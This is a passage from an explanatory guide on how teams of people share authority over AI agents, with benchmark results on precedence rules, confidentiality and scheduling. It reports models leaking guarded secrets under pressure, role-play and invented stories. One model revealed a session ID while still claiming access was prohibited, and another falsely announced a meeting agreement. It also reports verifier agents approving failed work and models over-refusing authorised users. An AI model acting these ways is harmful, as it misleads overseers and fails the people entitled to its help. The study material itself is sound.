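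A colleague can also check work independently, which agents often do badly. In *TeamBench* (2026), which split jobs between agents with separate roles, the verifying agents approved 49% of the work that failed the benchmark's own grading. But a human check loses much of its value if the person relies on the same AI. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) cites earlier research in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced the knowledge unique to each person, so larger teams could do worse. For example, a security engineer adds no independent check by asking the scanning agent whether the code is safe and repeating its answer.

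Finally, a colleague can take on some of the review, but coordinating with them also takes time. Suppose the agents' output needs ten hours of review a day and the manager has six. The colleague takes on four hours of the review, but the two of them spend half an hour a day agreeing on what the code should do. The manager now has six and a half hours of work, which is still too much. Each new person who instructs the agents may also give instructions that conflict with someone else's, and agents may have to wait for an answer from a person who is busy.

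### Process loss

The psychologist Ivan Steiner described these costs in *Group Process and Productivity* (1972) with a simple equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss.

Potential productivity is what a group could achieve if it made the best use of its members' knowledge, skill and time. Process loss is how far the group falls short of that. Some of the loss comes from poor coordination, and some from weaker motivation, as when each person assumes somebody else will do the checking.

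Suppose the code contains ten serious flaws. The scanning agent finds six, and the security engineer would spot three of the other four, so together they could find nine. If the team misses two of the engineer's warnings in a busy group chat, it fixes seven flaws and the process loss is two. Adding the engineer was still worthwhile, because the team fixed one more flaw than it would have with the agent alone. But if the engineer also demands a late change that introduces two new flaws, the team is worse off than with just the agent.

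Adding people therefore raises a group's potential more reliably than its actual performance. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (2026) compared groups of three and six people working without AI. The groups of six scored slightly lower for creativity (0.142 against 0.155), but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19). In *TeamBench*'s small study of human participants, teams of three had to work with the same separation of roles as the agents. Apart from lack of time, the reason they gave most often for failing was that information was split between the specification and the workspace.

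### One agent with up to two simulated colleagues

*Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) tested whether collaborators improve an agent's work. The agent worked alone or with one or two collaborators, all of them language models playing the part of people. The teams worked on the 38 archaeology tasks in DiscoveryBench, a benchmark for data analysis. One task was to find the century in which house sizes and daggers both declined significantly for the second time. Each team had to examine and analyze the data, then submit a hypothesis supported by evidence.

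One simulated colleague had instructions to act like a data analyst and focus on variables, filters and calculations. The other acted like a researcher and focused on the meaning of the question and the limits of the evidence. The agent and both colleagues ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers tested 13 combinations of team and working method three times on each task, for 1,482 sessions in total.

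With no set way of working together, the agent scored highest alone, at 0.71 out of 1. It scored 0.69 with the analyst, 0.68 with the researcher and 0.63 with both. The team with both exchanged 6.1 messages per session, compared with 3.5 in the teams with one colleague, and its simulated people did more of the work. But it got 0.19 on a separate score for how well the evidence supported the submitted answer, compared with 0.28 for the agent alone.

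One session shows how this happened. The team had to date a peak in copper, and the simulated analyst asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer matched the question. The request was sensible, but the agent didn't have to address it before submitting. It kept using its original method and submitted the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th.

Kotalwar and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the team wrote a shared record before starting work of who knew what, who was responsible for what, how the work would proceed and what evidence the answer needed. The second was approval gates, which blocked chosen actions until a particular participant approved them. In the full version, the team used its record to decide which actions needed approval and from whom, and all other actions went ahead as usual.

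The researchers also tested the shared record without gates, and gates whose approvers they had assigned in advance by type of action. The table gives average scores, with standard errors in parentheses. The agent alone scored 0.71 (0.05).

| Working method | With analyst | With researcher | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No set procedure | 0.69 (0.06) | 0.68 (0.07) | 0.63 (0.06) |
| Shared record only | 0.73 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.06) |
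| Gates assigned in advance | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.71 (0.05) | 0.64 (0.06) |
| Shared record and gates chosen by the team | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.73 (0.06) | 0.76 (0.05) |

The full version raised the three-member team's score by 0.13. Neither part did as well alone, perhaps because the record helps a team choose sensible approvers and the gates then make the agent wait for them. The comparison can't separate the two effects cleanly, since teams with gates alone didn't choose their own approvers. The full version also raised the number of messages per session from 6.1 to 18. The extra messages matter little when the people are simulated, but they would take up real colleagues' time.

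The standard errors are large compared with these differences. If the averages were independent, the difference between any two of the main results would have a standard error of about 0.07 or 0.08. The fall from 0.71 to 0.63 is then about one standard error, and the rise from 0.63 to 0.76 is about 1.7 standard errors. Comparing the teams task by task might give a more precise answer, because they all attempted the same 38 tasks. These results give reasonable evidence that the remedies helped the three-member team, but little evidence that the team with the remedies did better than the agent alone.

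The experiment was also better suited to finding the drawbacks of colleagues than their benefits. Each simulated colleague had different instructions but ran on the same underlying model as the agent, so it couldn't contribute the years of experience that a real security engineer would have. The experiment included only one agent, so its results apply only indirectly to teams of several people and several agents.

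Even so, the gates are a useful example of limited authority, since each gives a participant only a veto over particular actions. The three-member team performed best when the colleagues had binding authority over a few actions that the team had chosen.

### How a person takes part

Kotalwar and colleagues built their experiment on *Collaborative Gym*, in which Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) paired one person with one agent to plan trips, analyse data and write the related-work sections of research papers. When the person was simulated, the pairs often completed fewer tasks than an agent working alone, but did them better. Alone, an agent using GPT-4o completed 87% of travel plans, and the completed plans scored 0.59 on average. Paired with a simulated person, the best collaborative version of the agent completed 74%, with an average of 0.67. If unfinished plans count as zero, the lone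 agent scores slightly higher, 0.52 to 0.49, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet the pair scores higher, 0.64 to 0.57.

Real people did better than simulated users. In 150 sessions with 99 participants, every pair of person and agent finished because the participants made sure of it. Users preferred the joint result to what the agent produced alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections. Simulations may therefore exaggerate the drawbacks of adding a person. However, users may favour work they helped to produce. The agents are also now two years old. The researchers found communication failures in 65% of the real sessions, and current models would probably cause fewer.

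*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied how much simulated people took part in 397 tasks, including customer service, coding and bargaining. It compared agents working alone with agents that had a simulated partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve risky actions. Across five models, the partner raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points. GPT-4.1 gained 16.9 points, while the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B lost 0.2 because it couldn't make use of the help. Some of the gain comes from the benchmark's design, since many tasks gave the simulated person information the agent needed.

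The researchers then had the simulated person also volunteer information at a fixed point. They tested this with GPT-4.1 on coding and research tasks.

| Task | Agent alone | Partner responds to the agent | Partner also volunteers information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 39.1% | 52.2% | 63.5% |
| Research | 13.3% | 66.7% | 70.0% |

The averages rose, but volunteering information had mixed effects: 27 tasks that had failed now succeeded, and 13 that had succeeded now failed. Wu and colleagues attribute the new failures to input that came too early, repeated what the agent already knew, or distracted it.

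They also tested each kind of participation separately, which helps in deciding whether to consult someone or make them a principal. Some tasks included actions that needed human permission. The agent never took these actions without permission when the person could approve or block them. It avoided unauthorised actions in 51% of tasks when the person could only answer questions, and in 54% when the person could only give feedback.

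When requirements came from several stakeholders, feedback was more useful, recovering 35% of the tasks that the agent had failed alone, compared with 15% for approval powers and 24% for all three kinds of participation together. So someone with useful knowledge may only need to comment, but someone whose permission matters has to be able to stop the action. These results concern what people do rather than how many there should be, and every model tested is well behind current ones.

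### What real colleagues add

The best evidence on adding a second person comes from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2026) assigned 791 professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without a GPT-4 chatbot. Each pair combined a technical specialist with a commercial one. Participants spent a day developing solutions to real problems in their own business units, and experts rated the solutions without knowing which condition each came from.

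Without AI, pairs scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than individuals. With AI, adding a second person made almost no difference to average quality. Individuals with AI scored 0.37 standard deviations above individuals without it, and pairs with AI scored 0.39 above the same baseline. The chatbot also replaced some of the mix of expertise that a pair provides. Technical and commercial staff working alone proposed noticeably different kinds of solution without AI, but similar ones with it.

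About 15.0% of submissions from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with 7.7% from individuals with AI (p = 0.06). But a pair uses twice as many people. If two individuals with AI worked separately, each with a 7.7% chance, the chance of at least one top solution would be 1 − 0.923² = 14.8%, almost the same as for the pair. Somebody would then have to recognise the better solution, and AI didn't help with that. Pairs without AI chose the best of their five initial ideas about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people who had it. A colleague may be more useful as a judge who doesn't help with the drafting than as another person using the same chatbot.

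In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025), 2,234 people made advertisements for a think tank, each paired with either another person or a GPT-4o agent that could chat, edit text and choose images. People paired with an agent made 50% more advertisements each than people paired with a person, but human pairs still made about a third more per team because they had two people working. The teams with an agent wrote better text, chose worse images and produced advertisements that were more alike. When the researchers ran a sample of the advertisements on X, the two groups' advertisements performed about equally well. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much either kind of partner adds.

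There is less evidence about larger teams. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which human teams had no AI, one shared AI or one AI for each member. AI improved the quality, novelty and usefulness of their solutions by 2 to 4 percentage points, but giving each member an AI was no better than sharing one. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied 127 people in groups with varying proportions of agents, but they had to agree on shared descriptions, not delegate work.

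| Study | People | AI | Real or simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotalwar and colleagues | None, one or two | One agent | Simulated |
| Shao and colleagues | None or one | One agent | Both |
| Wu and colleagues | None, or the number the task calls for | One or more agents | Simulated |
| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | One or two | None or one chatbot | Real |
| Ju and Aral | Two, or one with an agent | None or one agent | Real |
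| 2024 experiment in *AI and jobs* | Teams | None, one shared, or one each | Real |

None of these experiments gave several real people authority over several agents working on the same job, so someone deciding whether to add a colleague has to infer the answer from simpler arrangements.

A person can also make a good AI system's results worse. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely between studies, but if the testing agent already finds more faults than a particular colleague, that colleague's approval may not improve the tests.

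The best expert may not be the best person to add, either. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people's scores rose by 16 to 24 percentage points when they worked with AI, but their skill at working with it was only moderately correlated with their skill at solving problems alone. A short trial with the agents would show how well someone works with them better than a job title would.

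Giving a team a procedure doesn't guarantee better work. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tested ways of organising AI use among 388 employees at the clothing company Gap Inc. One protocol, in which colleagues drafted documents together with AI as a shared tool, was associated with lower document quality, according to *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026). Procedures like those of Kotalwar and colleagues therefore need testing with real co-workers before a company makes them compulsory.

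### Choosing people for the release

The evidence supports adding people for specific reasons and giving them no more authority than those reasons require. For each candidate, the product manager can work through these steps:

1. Write down what the person would supply: a fact, an opinion, a decision, an independent check or hours of review. If nobody can name anything, leave the person out.
2. If the release needs a fact or an opinion, consult the person. The manager decides what to tell the agents.
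3. If the person must make a decision that the manager has no right to make, or must be able to stop an action, make that person a principal for those actions only.
4. If the release needs an independent check, have the person reach a judgement before seeing the agents' verdict. The check requires a veto only if the manager shouldn't be able to overrule it.
5. If the manager lacks time, hand over a whole part of the work together with its agents. Do this only if it saves more time than the extra coordination takes.
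6. Decide when each person's contribution will reach the work, and who or what will act on it.

Suppose the release adds a new payment page. The product manager is a principal because someone has to decide what the release contains and when it ships. If reviewing the code would take more time or skill than the manager has, the developer should also be a principal, with authority over the coding and testing agents. Otherwise, the developer can just answer questions.

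The security engineer should be a principal for deployment. A leak of payment details would be irreversible, and in this company only the security engineer can accept a serious vulnerability. The engineer therefore needs the power to hold the release, but not to change its features or reschedule it. The engineer should examine the riskiest code before reading the scanning agent's report, so that the agent's conclusions don't influence the check.

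The support lead knows which explanations confuse customers, and can read the drafts and send corrections to the product manager. Giving the support lead authority over the release-notes and help-page agents would make sense if the company held the lead responsible for the text, or if there were too much text for the manager to review.

A release that only corrects spelling on the help pages needs far fewer people.

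| Person | New payment page | Spelling corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Principal for content and timing | Only principal |
| Developer | Principal for the coding and testing agents | Not involved |
| Security engineer | Principal for deployment only | Not involved, if company rules allow |
| Support lead | Adviser on the drafts | Adviser if a correction might change the meaning |

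When it isn't clear whether someone should be a principal or an adviser, and no rule requires their approval, the manager can start by treating them as an adviser. If the support lead's corrections keep arriving after the help pages go live, the manager can ask for the corrections earlier or give the support lead authority over the help-page agent.

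## Settling whose instructions a shared agent follows

On release night, the product manager tells the deployment agent to ship. The security engineer, who has just found a flaw in the new payment page, tells the agent to wait. Both are principals, so the agent needs a rule for deciding whose instruction to follow.

Software companies now sell agents for teams. Slack Code, whose launch Nuñez (2026) reported in August, puts coding agents in chat channels where colleagues can watch and steer them. Cursor's *Multiplayer Agents Everywhere you Work* describes agents that teammates can redirect mid-run by joining a thread. These products make it easy for a second person to give an order, but the team still has to decide what happens when two orders conflict.

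### Why models expect one principal

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of messages, each with a role, usually system (standing instructions from whoever built the application), user or assistant. If four colleagues write to the same agent, the application normally puts all their messages under the user role and adds their names as text. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this format has no separate place for each person's identity, authority or private information. The model has to infer these from the wording.

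Training reinforces the habit. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give a model many prompts, each with one good response to imitate. They then usually train a second model to predict which responses people prefer, and use its scores as a reward. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is a single number for response *y* to prompt *x*, and it doesn't depend on who is asking. A reply that suits the product manager but not the security engineer still gets one score.

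Developers teach models to rank instructions by the channel they come through. Anthropic generally wants Claude to trust operators more than users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists OpenAI, developers and users as the sources of those instructions. Two colleagues typing into the same chat are both users, so neither ranking places one above the other, and whoever configures the agent has to add a rule that does.

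### The choice as a formal problem

Yang and colleagues describe the agent's decision as a constrained optimisation problem:

maximise Σᵢ *wᵢUᵢ*(*a*; *Cᵢ*, *pᵢ*) over *a* ∈ *A*, subject to *a* ∈ *F*(*S*, Π).

- *a* is an action, such as a reply or the use of a tool, and *A* is the set of actions the agent could take.
- *i* numbers the principals from 1 to *N*.
- *Uᵢ* is the utility of the action for principal *i*: how well it serves that person's task, preferences and privacy.
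- *Cᵢ* is the principal's private context, and *pᵢ* is their level of authority.
- *wᵢ* is the weight on that person's utility. It can't be negative, and someone outside the model sets it.
- *S* is the shared context, such as a team calendar.
- Π is the policy, and *F* is the set of actions the policy permits.

The policy's precedence rules forbid the agent from satisfying one person's request at the expense of a conflicting request from someone with more authority. Its access rules let the agent reveal private information only to people the policy authorises. Both kinds of rule apply however much breaking them would benefit other people, whereas a large enough benefit can override a weight.

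On release night, the deployment agent has three possible actions. Suppose they have these utilities for the two principals:

| Action | Product manager | Security engineer | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship everything tonight | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Ship without the payment page | 6 | 8 | 7 | 6.4 |
| Hold the whole release | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |

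With equal weights and no rules, the agent ships without the payment page, which is nobody's first choice. It ships everything if the manager's weight is above two thirds, and holds everything if that weight is below one third.

Precedence rules can change the answer without changing any of these utilities:

| Rule | What the agent may still do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority: the manager outranks the engineer | Ship everything | Everything ships tonight |
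| Authority by subject: the engineer decides about vulnerabilities, the manager about content and timing | Ship without the payment page, or hold | The manager chooses to ship without the page |
| Veto: the engineer can stop any deployment | Hold | Nothing ships until the engineer lifts the hold |

The numbers in the example are invented, and a real agent has no reliable way to obtain such numbers. Even if both people rated an outcome 10, they might not care about it equally. A rule can exclude an action without comparing how much each person cares, so rules are more practical than weights for a decision like this one.

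A veto also needs a default for when the person holding it doesn't respond. If the engineer is asleep when the manager gives the order, the agent ships the release under a veto because nobody has objected, but under an approval gate it waits until the engineer approves.

### How well models follow a stated rule

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on the Muses-Bench benchmark. They fixed the weights and rules in advance and stated the policy in the prompt, so the scores measure whether a model can follow a policy, not whether it can devise a fair one.

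In the first task, two to ten people of different rank send one agent conflicting instructions at once. A chief executive might order work on a new model to stop while an engineer asks to continue it and post updates on a personal blog. In 304 scenarios, the agent lists the requests it would accept. Its selection score, an F1 score, falls if it accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. In another 1,298 scenarios, it must carry out the instructions, which contain checkable requirements such as word limits. Its execution score is the share of requirements it meets.

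The confidentiality task has 216 scenarios. In each, the agent guards a resource such as a salary database and has a list of the people who may see it. Simulated people ask for the contents over several rounds. Some who are not on the list falsely claim authorisation, apply pressure or use role-play. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised people who learn nothing secret. The usefulness score is the share of authorised people who get what they asked for.

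The last task, also with 216 scenarios, is to find a meeting time that suits every required attendee. In half of them, people give their availability at the start, and in the other half they mention some constraints only when the agent asks.

| Model | Selecting instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Usefulness | Meetings arranged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
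| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.9 | 79.9 | 77.3 | 97.5 | 62.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models usually chose the right instructions, but they carried them out less accurately when instructions conflicted. GLM-5.3 met 94.2% of requirements when the instructions were compatible and 91.2% when they conflicted. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%. GPT-5.2 met most requirements when it had to carry out instructions, but when it had to choose among them, it left out more than half of those it should have accepted.

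Several models protected secrets by refusing too many requests. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked anything, but it gave authorised people what they needed only 60.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave nearly all of them what they needed but leaked far more. GLM-5.3 did well on both scores, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

Privacy also tends to weaken as a conversation goes on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, the much older Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised person access to a vault. It then gave out the secret session ID in response to a made-up story, while still saying that access was prohibited. A team that tests its agent with one forbidden question will miss these failures.

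Arranging meetings was the hardest task. Even GLM-5.3 succeeded only 85.2% of the time when people gave all their constraints at the start, and 75.0% when they didn't. Llama 3 70B once announced that everyone had agreed on Wednesday at 10:30, although one required attendee had just said he was available that day only at 11:00 or 14:00. As groups grew from 2 to 20 people, success rates fell and conversations got longer.

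All the people in these conversations were simulated, mostly by DeepSeek-V3. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to play them, the share of meetings arranged by the three retested agents fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, while privacy scores changed little. The 80.1% is therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how an agent would do in an office. Human raters gave 60 sampled confidentiality and meeting scenarios an average plausibility score of 4.18 out of 5, but nobody has shown that real colleagues would behave as the simulated ones did.

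### The same tasks with one principal

Yang and colleagues also tested four models on versions of the tasks in which only one person spoke to the agent. These tests come closest to comparing a one-person arrangement with a team, although they involve only one agent. In the meeting task, a single organiser answered the agent's questions using the same participants' calendars. In the instruction task, the agent saw only the request of one person with top authority. In the confidentiality task, the agent received the same questions without the other people in the conversation.

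The table gives each score first with several principals and then with one. The meeting scores are for scenarios where all constraints were known from the start.

| Model | Meetings arranged | Conflicting instructions carried out | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.4 → 89.7 | 73.6 → 66.5 | 78.3 → 89.6 | 97.4 → 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0 → 94.4 | 77.3 → 77.7 | 100.0 → 68.1 | 60.3 → 99.5 |
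| GPT-4o mini | 50.0 → 76.9 | 49.7 → 55.5 | 98.2 → 94.0 | 55.1 → 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 68.9 → 90.3 | 60.2 → 71.2 | 96.9 → 88.5 | 89.6 → 98.8 |

The clearest result is for meetings, where having a single organiser raised success by 15 to 32 points for every model, whether or not people disclosed everything at the start. The constraints were the same, so much of the difficulty lies in keeping track of separate people. But the organiser began with everyone's calendars, which somebody in an office would have to collect, and the experiment doesn't count that work. Appointing one person to speak for a team makes the agent's job easier partly by giving that person some of the work.

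When instructions conflicted, removing the other people helped the two weaker models, made no real difference to GPT-5.2 and made Claude Sonnet 4.5 worse. So conflict between people explains only some of the errors models make when people disagree.

All four models were more useful to an authorised person who was alone with them. Attackers in the conversation apparently made the models more cautious with everyone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less when an attacker was alone with it, but the other three models leaked more. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaks in 32% of conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that legitimate users in the conversation had reminded those three models of the policy.

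A group chat creates a further problem, because everybody in it reads the agent's reply. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested this with personal agents that spoke for one employee in a simulated team of 20. The agents had notes on the employee's private circumstances, such as a health condition, and had to answer practical questions about things like scheduling. Before each reply, they also received a note about who shouldn't learn the sensitive facts. GPT-5.5 revealed those facts in 14.2% of private replies and 26.7% of group replies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9.9% and 23.5%. Six of the seven models did at least six percentage points worse in the group than in private, while Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better.

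The number of things to check grows quickly as private facts and readers are added. With 10 facts and 19 readers, there are 190 combinations, and it is a leak if even one fact reaches a reader who shouldn't see it.

### What helps, in the prompt and outside it

Explaining the rule more carefully did not consistently help. Yang and colleagues gave the four models a verified list of everyone's identity, role and authority, along with a procedure for resolving conflicts. Accuracy on conflicting instructions rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance.

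They also tried filtering the requests before the model saw them, leaving only those from people with the highest authority. Accuracy rose by 15.3 points for GPT-4o mini and fell by 5.2 points for Qwen3-30B, the only other model they report for this test, though the drop could be chance. A filter can remove context the agent needs. If the deployment agent never sees the support lead's message about a customer who can't log in, it can't take the problem into account.

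Job titles can also interfere with how well an agent follows a written rule about authority. In one test, the prompt gave the most authority to people with junior titles and stated that authority came from ownership of the task. Three models followed the rule as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower. A company that puts a junior engineer in charge of security for a release should check that its agent obeys that engineer.

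*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves more of the job outside the model. Ordinary software looks up what each person may see and works out whose instructions take precedence. A separate copy of the model then answers each person without seeing anyone else's conversation. Finally, a program blocks any reply containing protected text that its reader isn't authorised to see.

On the confidentiality task from Muses-Bench, this system leaked nothing with any of four models, which was guaranteed because the program blocks exactly the text that the benchmark counts as leaks. The improvement in usefulness is more informative. Authorised people got their information 99% of the time instead of 60% with a DeepSeek model, and 59% instead of 26% with an OpenAI model.

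The system also followed instructions better. When instructions conflicted, accuracy rose from 31% to 78% with the OpenAI model and from 87% to 97% with the DeepSeek one. The model could retry replies that failed the same automatic checks the benchmark used for scoring, which inflates the result. But retries weren't the main reason for the improvement. On compatible instructions, the OpenAI model's accuracy rose from 42% to 83% without retries and to 91% with them. Giving each person a separate copy means each conversation has only one principal, which is what developers trained the models for.

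A program that searches for fixed text can't detect hints. If the agent advises the support lead not to promise customers anything about payments this week, the lead may guess that the payment page has a flaw. *InferPriv* (2026) found that readers could infer sensitive facts about a user from replies drafted by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes FlowSeal, a defence that tracks where information came from and controls its release outside the model. Under eight kinds of attack, it kept leaks of protected items between 0% and 3.3% but retained only 72.4% utility. The safest way to prevent hints is to keep the secret from the copy of the agent that talks to the support lead.

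### When people misstate what they want

In the instruction task, nobody studied the precedence rule and changed a request to exploit it, but real colleagues might. If an agent puts urgent requests first, people will soon describe most of their requests as urgent.

Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) studied this incentive in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*. In an assistance game, an agent acts for a person and has to learn their preferences from their behaviour. A single principal wants the agent to learn correctly. With several principals, the agent tries to maximise a combined measure, such as the sum of their payoffs, while each person tries to maximise their own payoff.

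The release example shows how someone can gain by misreporting their preferences. With equal weights, the agent ships without the payment page, an outcome worth 8 to the security engineer. If the engineer falsely reports that this option is worth 0, the option's total drops from 7 to 3. The agent then holds the release, which is worth 10 to the engineer.

An agent that averages people's requests is also easy to manipulate. Suppose three people want to ship on days 2, 5 and 8, and the agent picks the average, day 5. The person who wants day 8 can get it by asking for day 17, because (2 + 5 + 17)/3 = 8. In a small simulated grid, Fickinger and colleagues computed demonstrations that mislead a standard preference-learning method in much the same way.

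No rule removes this incentive in every case. Fickinger and colleagues base their proof on a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. They call a rule "straightforward" if each person has a best strategy that doesn't depend on what the others do. A straightforward rule that doesn't involve chance must either allow only two outcomes or let one person decide. One that does involve chance must be a random mixture of these two kinds of rule.

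The proof assumes that people may have any preferences and care only about their own payoff. It also assumes that they care much less about what they do while the agent is learning than about what it does afterwards. It implies that lying will sometimes benefit them, but not that they will lie.

If the only choices on release night are to ship or to wait, a veto gives nobody a reason to misreport. If the agent can also ship without the payment page, a veto may give someone a reason to do so. Deciding by seniority avoids this problem because the manager decides alone, but it ignores what the engineer wants. Dividing authority by subject lets an engineer who wants more time call a minor flaw serious. The team can reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand on what counts as serious.

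One solution works when people's preferences follow a simple pattern. For example, if everyone prefers dates closer to their own favourite, the agent can use the median request instead of the average. The median of days 2, 5 and 8 is day 5, and it stays day 5 if the person who asked for day 8 asks for day 17 instead. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in a follow-up also called *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, note that many real preferences don't follow such a simple pattern.

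One proposal is for the agent to learn from choices that affect the people who make them. Suppose three people vote among three options, with ties broken at random. One voter values the options at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the other two vote for the second and third options. An honest vote produces a three-way tie, worth 0.33 on average, while voting for the second option secures 0.4, so the voter gains by being dishonest. But if people vote by acting, and also receive the value of their own action, honesty is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and dishonesty 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. The share of possible valuations in which a voter can gain by misreporting falls from one third to one ninth, and to zero if people's own actions matter enough to them.

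A coding agent could use this idea by learning a developer's priorities from which bugs the developer spends time fixing first, instead of from the label "urgent", which takes no effort to add. The follow-up gives the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016. Pranksters taught it racist remarks in less than a day. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks have consequences.

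Both papers also suggest sharing control. The agent lets each person in turn choose what it does, but carries out a choice only if that person hasn't made it before. People start with their favourite and work down, which reveals their whole ranking. Knowing only their favourites can mislead, because the option with the highest total value may be nobody's first choice. For example, if two people value three options at 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, 0.4, 0.6, the middle option has the highest total. Even with this procedure, the best total can exceed the one achieved by a factor on the order of √(*M* log *M*) in the worst case, where *M* is the number of options. The procedure might suit small, repeated decisions, such as which bug to fix next, but a team can't try out every version of a release.

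These are mathematical results about selfish people, tested only on toy problems. The danger is probably smaller in an office, because colleagues usually want the release to succeed and have to work together afterwards. But the danger is still a reason not to let an agent settle disputes by adding up how strongly people say they feel.

### Writing the rule for the release

The team should write the precedence rule before the agent starts work, and keep it short enough for everyone to remember. For the new payment page, it could be:

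- The product manager decides what the release contains and when it ships.
- The security engineer can hold any deployment, and only the engineer or a named deputy can lift the hold.
- An order to ship covers only the version that existed when the manager gave it. If the code changes, the agent needs a new order.
- The deployment agent treats messages from anyone else as information.

Under this rule, the agent holds the release on the night of the dispute. The manager can then propose a version without the payment page, and the engineer can lift the hold for that version. They reach the compromise themselves, so the agent doesn't have to estimate how much each of them wants it.

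The rule belongs in the agent's standing instructions, which take priority over chat messages in most models. Yang and colleagues recommend basing authority on explicit policy, such as ownership or delegation, and letting users contest the agent's decisions. They chose the fixed hierarchies in Muses-Bench to make scoring possible, not as an example for companies to copy.

Somebody also has to control changes to the rule, because a person who can edit it during a dispute can settle the dispute in their own favor. For this release, changes could require agreement from both the manager and the engineer and take effect only from the next release.

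Anthropic wants Claude to be more wary of instructions that unlock behaviour than of instructions that ask for more caution. A team can apply the same idea by letting more people pause a release than approve one. For example, anyone on the release team might be able to pause a deployment for half an hour while the agent contacts the engineer. But if the release fixes a security hole that attackers are already using, waiting can be the riskier choice, so the team may want to let only the engineer stop it.

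The model shouldn't be the only thing enforcing the rule. The deployment tool can check for a hold and block deployment while one is in force, so the agent can't ship because it misread a message. The tool also has to verify who placed the hold, which requires protection against impostors as well as the rule.

Access to information needs the same treatment. With SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026), a team shares an agent's skills, but each person's conversations with it stay private and it keeps separate memories for each user. Teams can invite the agent into a Slack channel, where everyone sees its replies. There, it should be able to retrieve only what every member may see. If the support lead is in the channel, the engineer should discuss the details of the flaw with the agent privately.

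No rule covers everything, so the team should list the situations in which the agent must ask. It should ask when two principals disagree and the rule doesn't settle the matter, when an instruction might fall under either person's authority, and when it can't tell whether everyone who will read a reply is allowed to see the information in it. The instructions should also name the person to ask, what the agent does while it waits, and what happens if nobody answers. For example, the agent might send the manager and the engineer one message quoting both instructions, hold the release, and call the head of product if nobody answers within 30 minutes. Recording the answer will help if people later disagree about who was responsible. Questions take up people's attention, so if the same one keeps coming up, the team should add the answer to the rule.

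The team can test all of this before release night. It can send the agent conflicting instructions in both orders, give a junior colleague the authority to hold a release, and ask repeatedly for a secret over ten rounds. It should also include ordinary requests from people entitled to an answer, because an agent that refused everyone would pass every leak test.

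## Setting permissions when each person brings an agent

The team has a rule for what the deployment agent should do when two of its principals disagree. The developer's coding agent doesn't need such a rule, because only the developer directs it. But the security engineer, the support lead and their agents also send it messages, and it can read the developer's files, run programs and send email. The developer has to decide what the others can get it to do.

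### Owners and non-owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls the person who configures an agent its owner. The owner controls the environment the agent runs in and can change or withdraw its permissions. A non-owner is anyone who interacts with the agent without that control.

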